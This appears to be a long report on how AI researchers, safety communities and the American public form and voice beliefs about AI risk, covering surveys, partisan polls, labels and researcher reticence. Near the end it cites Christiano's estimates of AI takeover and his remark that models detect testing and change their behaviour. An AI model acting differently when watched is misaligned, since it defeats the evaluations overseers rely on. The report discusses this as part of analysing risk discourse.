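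AI Impacts, which ran the survey, collected these answers in October 2023, more than three years ago. It reported that researchers' expected dates for human-level AI had moved one to five decades earlier in the 14 months since its previous survey. ChatGPT came out during those months, so researchers seem to have changed their forecasts in response to evidence, although the two surveys did not question exactly the same people.

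More recent surveys suggest greater concern. In the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cited against the conspiracy theories, more than half of the researchers gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. We can't infer their p(doom) from this view about policy, and some of them may also be optimists by the 2023 definition.

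Survey results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question much like the one from 2023 to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, the median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. Slightly different wording and advances in AI between the two surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event about extinction are also more likely than most to be worried about it.

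Asking the same people repeatedly is a better way to find out whether they change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute now does this with a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes the first updates to a question that panelists answered in summer 2025.

One question asked the panel's experts what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most closely matched a scenario of rapid AI progress, and the average answer was 23%. As a reader pointed out in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, this figure is a forecast of panelists' responses, not the probability of rapid progress. An expert could be certain what the world would look like in 2030 and still expect only 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the wording of its report.

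### Choosing beliefs to suit oneself

None of these studies could detect whether someone chose a forecast because of what it implied about them. Andy Masley, an independent writer on AI safety and effective altruism (Mounk, 2026, *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem*), noticed himself doing this. In *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options*, Masley (2026) writes that he is "very strongly motivated by the type of guy I'd be" if he held a given belief about AI.

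Masley is cheerful, likes markets and thinks technology has made life enormously better. He wants to be the opposite of the Unabomber, who killed people in a campaign against industrial society. He is therefore drawn to the view that AI will make the world very strange without endangering anyone's survival, a future he feels ready for. When he walks past his local bookshop in Washington, the risk of catastrophe seems shallow and unreal. He would rather be someone in a tasteful overshirt who knows about obscure philosophy books than someone who argues about AI risk. He compares forming his views this way to filling a plate at a buffet, with a little effective altruism, a little faith in capitalism and some ordinary techno-optimism.

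He doesn't defend this. He writes that the same feelings would have led him to play down the world wars and the danger of nuclear war. But he also describes a time he overcame them. Shortly before COVID closed the school where he taught, while most of his colleagues were laughing off the idea, he began telling his pupils to take their belongings home every day. He disliked being the local prophet of doom, but the virus was spreading too fast for him to believe anything else.

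Masley's essay is one person's account of his own mind, and people are often wrong about why they believe things. But it is more credible than most accusations of bias, because he is accusing himself and casting doubt on the conclusion he would like to reach. The same pressure could push someone else towards pessimism. A reader who commented on the adversarial collaboration noted that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, which is a flattering belief. A young researcher might also prefer to be the serious person who sees the danger while everyone else goes about ordinary life.

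### How identity can produce a disagreement about facts

Masley's account is compatible with the study of Fridman's guests because they answer different questions. Koçak and colleagues identified which claims people disagree about, while Masley describes why a person might find one of those claims attractive. If he had given in to that attraction and been interviewed by Fridman, he would have said that AI will probably develop gradually and that society will adapt, without mentioning that he wanted to be a certain type of guy. The models would have recorded only a forecast and a causal claim.

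The same pattern appears in research on identity-protective cognition. When people's loyalties distort how they read a table about gun control, they still end up disagreeing about a factual question, which is whether gun control works. So a disagreement about facts may still be caused by identity.

A small bias at each step of an argument can produce a large gap in p(doom). Suppose that catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn, and that a neutral person would give each a 70% chance if the earlier ones had happened. A hopeful person who rates each at 60% gets a p(doom) of 0.6⁵, or about 8%, while a worried person who rates each at 80% gets 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Nobody could show that either was being unreasonable about any single step, and both could sincerely say that they disagreed only about the evidence.

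Identity can influence people's forecasts more when evidence is slow to arrive. Masley's forecast about his school came true within about two weeks, and an absurd one would soon have embarrassed him. The concerned participants and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were forecasting events up to 2100, and the answers to even the best questions they could find for 2030 would leave most of their disagreement unresolved. Someone who chose a p(doom) to please their friends could keep it for decades without being caught out.

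The collaboration also produced a direct sign of social influence. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Relying on peers can be sensible, because a well-informed colleague's change of mind suggests they have learned something. But it works only if some people respond to the evidence and not just to each other. If everyone waits for the others to change their minds first, the group can go on agreeing long after the evidence has changed.

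Studies so far suggest that the camps argue mostly about forecasts and causes, and that many researchers hold hopes and fears that fit neither camp. It is much less clear how many people based their forecasts on evidence about AI and how many adopted them because of who else held them. Koçak and colleagues worry that disagreements about forecasts could turn into conflicts of identity and value. Testing AI systems could still resolve the forecasting disagreements, but it would do little to persuade people who have already decided which results to believe.

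## What the labels do to public opinion and policy debate

Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman and 83% with Dario Amodei. Far more know which political party they prefer. If the quarrel between AI optimists and pessimists divides the public, it will probably be because views on AI have become part of being a Democrat or a Republican, as Trump's "hoax" posts encouraged.

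### How far apart the parties are

Until the summer of 2026, Democrats and Republicans were close in their views on AI. In a Fox News poll reported in December 2025 (Balara, 2025), 8 in 10 registered voters wanted careful development of AI, while 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Democrats were more likely to favor caution, but most Republicans did too. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported the following May that 77% of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

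Other polls from 2026 give very different impressions of the gap, largely because the pollsters asked different questions. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026), from July, reports how many people saw at least some risk to society. Later that month, YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* covered whether people thought AI was advancing too quickly. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll from 15 and 16 September, 1,007 likely voters said whether they put safety or innovation first. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives the share who called AI's risks "very serious" between 18 and 21 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force,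 and the hoax claim that fails*, cites a New York Times and Siena College survey of 1,503 likely voters about data centres.

| Answer | When (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | July | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | 15–16 September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | July | 68% | 56% | 12 |
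| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI's risks are very serious | 18–21 September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Opposed to building data centres for AI | September | 75% | 47% | 28 |

Nearly everyone sees some risk, but Democrats are more likely to think it is severe. Pollsters therefore find agreement when they ask whether people are worried, but a partisan divide when they ask whether people are very worried. The gap is widest on data centres, but even there nearly half of Republicans disagreed with the president, who had called the campaign against them a Democratic hoax. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said the data centre companies had dug their own grave.

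Democrats and Republicans differ most about AI when it involves issues they already argued about. In the AP-NORC survey, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar answers from both parties. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats cared more about the environment. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, found something similar when they asked 1,756 Americans how companies should adjust what AI systems produce. Support for making the systems accurate and safe was strong, but political ideology mattered more when the aim was to have AI portray society as it ought to be.

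Neither party has established itself as the one voters trust on AI. In mid-September, slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle it, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. In the AP-NORC survey, Democrats led by only 23% to 21%, and 39% trusted neither party. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, so some respondents may have picked a party because the interviewer offered only two choices. Ortutay and Sanders report that even among people who identify with a party, only about half think their party is the better one on AI.

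### Before and after the "hoax" posts

Trump called AI risk a hoax on 14 September. In the *Trump and AI* poll over the next two days, Republicans still put safety ahead of innovation by 73% to 18%. While 77% of them approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% weren't sure. They hadn't yet adopted his view of AI as part of supporting him, though one poll can't show whether they were moving towards it.

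Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked the same question three times and subtracted the share of people who view AI unfavourably from the share who view it favourably. Among Republicans the result was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 between 1 and 5 October. At first sight, the rise after September suggests that Trump's campaign worked. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported the September results three days after the campaign's posts, but from a file dated 14 September, so the interviews probably took place before the posts.

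Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the 16-point rise among Republicans. If each poll included about 400 Republicans, chance could easily produce a change of up to about 13 points. But the figure for all Americans also rose, by 10 points, from −9 to +1. If Republicans were two-fifths of the sample, they contributed 6.4 of those points, so everyone else's rating rose by about 6. Perhaps only the remaining 10 points of the Republican rise need an explanation specific to Republicans, and chance could produce a gap of that size.

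Trump also held an AI summit in those weeks, where he argued that companies should regulate themselves, and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". Alternatively, September may have been the unusual month. Warnings about AI had spread quickly just before the posts, and Republicans may have returned to their usual opinion once the news turned to other subjects. Finally, people can like AI without thinking it is safe.

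A comparison between the two polls about AI's speed is even less conclusive, because the result depends on how one treats people who gave no opinion. From July to late September, the share who thought AI was moving too fast rose by 8 points among Democrats and fell by 2 among Republicans. AP-NORC (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.7 points for its 669 Republicans, so on these figures only Democrats may have changed their views. But about 11% of YouGov's respondents gave no opinion, compared with about 1% of AP-NORC's. If these people were equally common in both parties, leaving them out raises the July figures to about 76% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. The share then stays the same among Democrats and falls by 9 points among Republicans.

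The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) provides a better basis for a test. Its researchers asked Americans the same questions, including whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, in February and March and again in June and July. If they repeated the survey, preferably with the same people, they could compare any change among Republicans after September with the ordinary drift between the first two rounds. Republican opinion had also been shifting before Trump's posts. Gallup (2026) found that Republicans had the most trust on AI of any political group, but that their trust had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year.

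There is no good evidence yet that the campaign changed Republicans' minds about AI's dangers, though it may have made some of them like AI more. It didn't end the demand for rules. Three weeks later, most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos survey wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

### Fear of extinction and fear of everything else

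Researchers have tested much more directly whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as many AI ethics researchers complain. Such talk might add to hype and investment, but Swoboda and colleagues question whether these would distract people from present harms. Investors' excitement about AI could also make regulators pay more attention to its faults.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract readers from immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a cause of immediate harm or a source of benefits. Participants then rated how worried they were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. People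 worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe regardless of which headlines they had read.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence of how headlines affect individual readers in the short term. But survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so money for alignment research might still displace money for studying bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas make documented harms less visible to institutions. Researchers might test the claim better by asking officials to divide a fixed budget between dangers after reading about one of them.

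The experiments also tested the effect of stories about risk, not the effect of the labels. A reader can become more worried about extinction without thinking any worse of accelerationists.

### Putting a name on a policy

To measure a label's effect, researchers have to hold a policy constant and change only the label. Political scientists have often done this with party labels. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes a 2016 experiment by Mullinix in which some people read the parties' real positions on taxes and others read them reversed. Mullinix also varied whether people were told that the parties were polarised and how personally important the policy seemed.

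Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several subjects, so in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019) Barber and Pope could truthfully attribute either one to him. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held, especially those who identified strongly with the party or knew little about politics. Something similar could happen with AI, because most Americans consider it a low priority (Boudreau found that only 16% named it as a priority) and people usually hold weaker views on subjects they think about less.

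The same design would work for AI, since Trump signed the June order on early access to advanced models and then called the danger a hoax in September. An experimenter could describe a plan for compulsory testing to everyone, then tell one randomly chosen group about the June order, another about the September posts and a third about neither. If Republicans' support for the plan depended heavily on which they had heard, September polls would have measured their opinion of Trump as much as their opinion of AI.

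A second experiment could test the word "doomer". Everyone would read the same argument for testing AI models, but its author would be described to some as "an AI researcher", to others as "a researcher worried about catastrophe" and to the rest as "an AI doomer". Comparing the last two is essential, because both describe a worried person but only one uses the insult. Participants would then say whether the argument was sound, whether the author was honest and whether they supported the policy. They would also say what they thought "doomer" meant, since the word can have little effect on public opinion if most voters don't recognise it.

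Such an experiment would need to be large. Suppose about half of Republicans support testing and the label changes that by 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of significance, the researchers would need

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Republicans in each group, or about 4,700 in all, seven times as many as AP-NORC interviewed. A smaller study that found no effect could easily have missed one.

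### What happened with climate change

Climate change is the usual cautionary example of a scientific question becoming partisan. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or spare developing countries from limits. At that time, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told pollsters that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, although the evidence for warming had become stronger, only about two-fifths of Republicans said so, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats.

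The climate debate is a reason not to take much comfort from the Senate's 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws in 2025. Senators were once unanimous on climate, yet their supporters divided over it within a decade.

The Republican presidential candidate in 2008, John McCain, wanted limits on carbon emissions, so the party's leaders may not be the main cause of that division. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) offers another explanation. It found that news reports carried more messages about climate change from Democratic leaders than from Republican ones, and that Republican scepticism tended to rise after the Democratic messages. On this account, many Republicans decided what to think by noticing who was most concerned, and the best known of those people was Al Gore, a Democratic vice-president. Timing alone can't prove this, because the economy, industry campaigns and the cost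 of proposed laws were also changing.

If Merkley and Stecula are right, Democrats who want AI regulation could lose Republican support for it by making it their party's cause. Two of the three main bills before Congress in December had only Democratic sponsors. Trump also linked the issue to Democrats in his list of hoaxes.

AI differs from climate change in ways that may slow the partisan division. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for a slowdown in AI, whereas oil companies didn't ask governments to slow oil production. Several well-known Republicans want tighter rules. People also experience AI directly, while nobody can see the planet's average temperature. In a Navigator Research survey, 56% of Americans said they used AI every week. That experience could just as easily reassure them as worry them, but either way it gives them a basis for their opinions besides their party.

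Some of the shift in opinion so far has been towards agreement. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023 among local Republican officials, and from 75% to 84% among Democratic ones. The gap halved, although the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Even on the environment, where AI seems most likely to inherit the partisan divide over climate, EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* shows a 13-point gap between the parties, the smallest for any industry in the survey. But opinion on AI could still divide, since climate opinion took about ten years to do so and AI has been a major political issue for only a few.

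### How a label could spoil a debate, or help it

People who dislike the labels fear that listeners will judge an argument by who makes it. Insiders have done this at least occasionally, as when one dismissed Trump's draft order because doomers wanted it. Barber and Pope's results make it plausible that voters do it too. But the September polls are some evidence against this, because most Republicans still preferred safety after their president told them who was behind the alarm.

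Labels might also make compromise look like betrayal. If voters see a bill as a battle between people who love humanity and people who don't, they may think a legislator who accepts half of it has sold out. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, may be an example from climate politics. He proposed a carbon tax and then lost his party's 2010 primary heavily, though his vote to rescue the banks had also angered those voters. In AI policy this is still mostly a fear. Scott Wiener amended SB 1047 to win support and later passed a narrower law, and the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Pollsters could measure the problem by asking each side's supporters whether they would think less of a representative who settled for a weaker bill.

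There is better evidence that dividing the public into two camps hides people in between. In Navigator Research's October poll, 67% of Americans found AI's medical advances appealing, and 75% were concerned about criminals and other bad actors using it for things like cyberattacks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% felt both ways. Sorting the public into optimists and pessimists would put each of these people on a side they only half belong to. Politicians who believe in the two camps could easily underestimate how many voters want both faster cures and stricter rules, though the poll doesn't show that the labels caused anyone to overlook these voters.

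The case for labels is that they help voters who don't have time to study policy. According to Quinnipiac, 71% would rather vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails on AI, but few of them will read a bill to find out who does. Lupia showed in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) how well a simple signal can work. In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated, competing proposals about car insurance. People who knew almost nothing about the proposals, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like people who had studied them.

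That worked because voters could tell from the industry's position how a proposal would affect them. "Doomer" and "accelerationist" are much less informative. Musk and OpenAI each switched sides between SB 1047 and the June order, so a voter who relied on either one's supposed camp would have guessed wrong at least once. Party is not yet much more useful, because Republican officeholders disagree with each other about AI. A voter who wants stricter rules would learn more from a list of a particular bill's supporters, including companies.

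## What researchers say and what they hold back

Voters and legislators who want to know how dangerous AI is depend largely on the people who study and build it, and those people don't always say what they think. A contract may forbid them to criticise their employer. They may fear sounding foolish or falling out with friends in their own camp, or they may wrongly believe that most of their colleagues disagree with them. Interviewers also tend to ask for a single p(doom), which can't convey how unsure someone is. Some of these pressures make researchers sound calmer than they are, and others more alarmed.

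### Contracts and jobs

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or tell anyone that the agreement existed. People who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and later led the team that wrote *AI 2027*, refused even though he put the equity at about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That July, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had banned criticism, and said it would not enforce the ban against anyone who raised concerns about safety.

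A secret agreement like this makes silence hard to interpret. Before May 2024, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who never criticised OpenAI was happy with the company or had signed away the right to complain.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signers asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risk and to support open criticism. They also asked for an anonymous way to report concerns to boards, regulators and an independent organisation, and for a promise not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help much, because those laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signers was legal.

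California's SB 53 has filled part of that gap since January 2026. It bars the largest developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the conduct they report is legal. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. These developers must also give the same employees an anonymous way to report such dangers inside the company. In the European Union, whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

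SB 53's protection is narrow, however. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and it protects reports to officials and managers rather than posts on social media. It would probably not protect someone who trained models and warned the public directly.

Companies can still dismiss people for leaking. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. A company may have good reasons to protect its secrets, but employees who can't tell which facts about safety count as secrets may say nothing.

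A career can affect what people believe as well as what they say. Yoshua Bengio was an academic and had no shares that an employer could threaten to take away, yet for years he played down his colleagues' warnings. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, writes that he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He fell into "the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would deal with it in time. When ChatGPT came out, he realised that the field was much further along than he had assumed, and he could no longer reassure himself this way.

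The pressure Bengio describes is believable, although people who explain a change of mind often make the story neater than it was. He has also since devoted his career to reducing AI risk, so he might now find it painful to learn that the danger was small. Whistleblower laws could not remove the pressure he describes, because researchers who have talked themselves out of a worry have nothing to report.

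### The fear of sounding dramatic

The best evidence that scientists tone down frightening conclusions comes from climate research. James Hansen argued in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) that his colleagues were understating how fast ice sheets might melt. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier predictions with what had happened. They found that scientists had underestimated several effects of warming and overestimated effects less often. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

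Sea level is one of the clearest examples. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises research for governments, published projections in 2001 that implied a rise of slightly under 2 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Satellites measured 3.3 millimetres a year. In 2007 the panel projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, the danger scientists understood least, because nobody could model it well.

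Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists' professional values are the cause. Scientists admire restraint and detachment, so they may demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. They are also penalized more for overstating a danger than for understating it. Writers were still mocking Paul Ehrlich's forecasts when he died in 2026, but few people could name anyone who set the IPCC's sea-level range too low.

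Climate scientists haven't underestimated everything. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for differences between expected and actual emissions. The IPCC also exaggerated in 2007, when it reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Caution seems to have distorted the sea-level projections more than the temperature ones, perhaps because scientists understood ice sheets less well.

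The climate research makes it plausible that AI researchers also understate the danger, since forecasts of an AI catastrophe depend even more on judgement. Researchers who talked about extinction before ChatGPT risked ridicule, as the insults in Roman Yampolskiy's catalogue show. But a researcher who gives a p(doom) usually speaks alone, whereas IPCC authors must agree on each line of their summaries with government representatives, which favours cautious wording. A dramatic forecast about AI can also win its author a large audience. Nobody can yet check forecasts of an AI catastrophe against the outcome.

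### Mistaken beliefs about colleagues

People sometimes hide an opinion because they wrongly think few others share it. When most members of a group make this mistake about each other, psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance. For example, a young researcher might avoid a subject she thinks is important because she expects reviewers to dismiss it, even though they privately agree with her.

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues looked for such mistakes in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, they asked researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements and then what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers in the field's main conferences and journals in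 the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up versions of existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| The field concentrates too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should make more use of neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| Most research in the field is of dubious scientific value | 67% | about 48% |
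| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

Respondents' guesses about the field were furthest off on scaling, which means making models bigger and training them on more data. Only about one researcher in six believed that scaling would solve everything. A typical respondent doubted this but thought that about half the field believed it. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses were wrong by 20.9 percentage points on average, more than any other group.

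Language researchers judged each other's views on AGI well, however. About 58% thought AGI should be a significant priority for the field, and 57% thought recent work was a significant step towards it. They also guessed that their colleagues were split near the middle on these questions. If they avoided talking about AGI in 2022, it probably wasn't because they wrongly thought that hardly anyone else took it seriously.

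About 36% of respondents considered it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents objected that the comparison was too extreme and said they would have agreed with a milder one, so the share worried about serious harm was probably higher.

The survey also supports the complaint that pessimists get too much attention. 87% of respondents expected their field to have a good effect on the world, but on average respondents guessed that share more than 15 points too low. Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may be overrepresented in public discussion. About 23% expected a good overall effect and also thought a catastrophe was plausible, so some researchers in this field, too, were both optimistic and fearful.

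These answers are more than four years old. The majority's scepticism about scaling looks much less convincing now, although companies have also added new training methods since then. The respondents were disproportionately American, and 37% had heard about the survey through Twitter, so they may have had unusual ideas about what their colleagues thought.

Later surveys show widespread concern but leave open whether researchers misjudge each other's views. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cited against the conspiracy theories, 72% of researchers said AI safety research should have a higher priority. Without respondents' guesses about each other's views, we can't tell how many of them thought they were in a minority.

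### Conformity among people who fear AI

In the AI safety community, worry about extinction is normal, so a researcher there may find it harder to admit to a p(doom) of 0.1% than to one of 50%. In 2025 a LessWrong member who had joined the community in 2011 wrote a post called *Consider chilling out in 2028*. The post proposed that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 felt basically the same as 2025.

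The writer thought the danger was real but that the "desperate tone" came from people telling each other how bad things were until they reached a consensus on doom. The writer said they had also spent about two decades trying to frighten others into giving money, spreading the alarm or working on alignment. The writer thought this would make sense in a burning house, but in a house sinking slowly into quicksand, years of fear would leave everyone just as trapped and also exhausted. The community had, in the writer's view, lost the hopeful vision it had in 2011 and needed a future to aim for as well as one to avoid.

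The writer also speculated that many members were expressing trauma from infancy. This claim is nearly impossible to check, and it invites readers to diagnose people instead of answering their arguments. The writer admitted being unsure and said that anyone with good reasons for their view of AI could sensibly ignore the claim.

In the best objection to *consider chilling out in 2028*, one reader replied that most people they knew with fairly short forecasts thought AGI was most likely to arrive between about 2032 and 2037, so they would learn little from a quiet 2028. The writer hadn't known this because they had mostly heard people worry about the next few years. Readers also pointed out that short forecasts spread more easily than long ones, so someone who judges the community by what people share will think it more alarmed than it is. Language researchers made a similar mistake about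 scaling.

A commenter who had apparently worked on *AI 2027* said that its forecast of a short timeline had been sincere. The commenter's own forecast had moved later by about a year over the past year, to a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and the commenter described the change as "really nice, psychologically".

Another commenter explained how a consensus could do harm even if it was correct and nobody was afraid to disagree with it. Suppose everyone rightly thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years. If each funder separately backs the projects that look best given those odds, a project that needs 30 years may get no money, despite the 30% chance that AGI will take longer than ten years.

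Other members have complained about exaggeration. *cutting ai safety down to size*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleged that people raise their p(doom) almost to certainty because they think only near-certain doom would justify regulation. The writer thought it was reasonable to demand safety at much lower risk. A reader who had spent several years in the community outside San Francisco didn't recognise this description, and had often heard people say that a 1%, 5% or 10% risk was enough. *You will be OK* tried to reassure young readers. It advised them to concentrate on the futures they could influence, much as Americans and Russians had gone about their lives under the threat of nuclear war.

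These discussions show that people can challenge the community's mood on its own forums and get mostly civil replies. But the critics disagreed mainly about tone, dates and degree, and none argued that AI was safe. Someone whose job or grant depends on the danger being large has more to lose by disagreeing than an occasional commenter does.

People may also struggle to agree in 2028 on whether the proposal's condition has been met. The writer wanted people to reconsider if they had seen "more evidence of increasing direness than of actual manifest doom". The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 could fit that description, since it was alarming and nobody was hurt. But people would also expect incidents like it on the way to a real catastrophe.

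### One number for many beliefs

Geoffrey Hinton has given two estimates of the risk from AI that differ by a factor of about five. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years at 10%. It also quotes him as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was "more than 50%". Hinton explained then that he usually gave a lower number because people he knew thought the risk was smaller.

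Hinton can give both numbers honestly. One is his own reading of the evidence, and the other is adjusted for the chance that his colleagues have understood something he hasn't. But if everyone adjusts in this way, the public will underestimate how much experts disagree. Suppose one researcher privately thinks the risk is 50% and another thinks it is 2%, for an average of 26%. If each moves halfway to the average before speaking, they will report 38% and 14%. The average stays the same, but the gap halves from 48 points to 24. If they do the same next year with each other's published numbers, the gap will halve again without any new evidence.

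A single number also leaves out the conditions attached to it. Paul Christiano, whose older estimates included a 22% chance that AI takes over, gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The journalist Paul Wells reported the first lecture in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). Christiano gave more estimates a week later on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Constantin (2026) summarised them in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

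| Event | Period | Assumption | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Next year | His overall expectation | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| AI takeover | Next year | Developers race ahead without precautions | Significantly more than 10% |
| AI takeover | Next three years | Development continues as fast as possible | About 50% |
| Superintelligence | Next year | The industry doesn't slow down | About one in three |

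Christiano's estimates of 10% and one in three rest on different assumptions about whether the industry slows down, so dividing the first by the second doesn't show that he thinks superintelligence would take over about 30% of the time. He also doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Testing may not remove that uncertainty, since he said in one lecture that models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

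The subtitle of Wells's article is "AI will probably kill most of us", which is stronger than the remarks he quotes. Christiano said that a takeover would leave people unable to stop the machines, and that it was reasonably likely that many would die. He also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. But the most likely cause of death can still have a low probability. Ischaemic heart disease, the leading cause worldwide, accounts for only about 13% of deaths.

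Some people put much less thought into their estimates than readers might assume from the numbers. In *my ai vibes are shifting*, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum lowered their p(doom) from 5% to "like 1%". The writer called the change "vibewise", warned that it might be very wrong and had written the post in about 30 minutes. A chart of those two numbers alone would show the risk falling by four-fifths. Interviewers could reduce this problem by asking people for a range, their assumptions and what would change their minds.

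### The warnings of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He posted that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not be making decisions about such risks alone.

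*'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, said Coxon reached 100 million people within two days. His posts had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike received when he resigned in 2024 after helping to lead OpenAI's alignment research.

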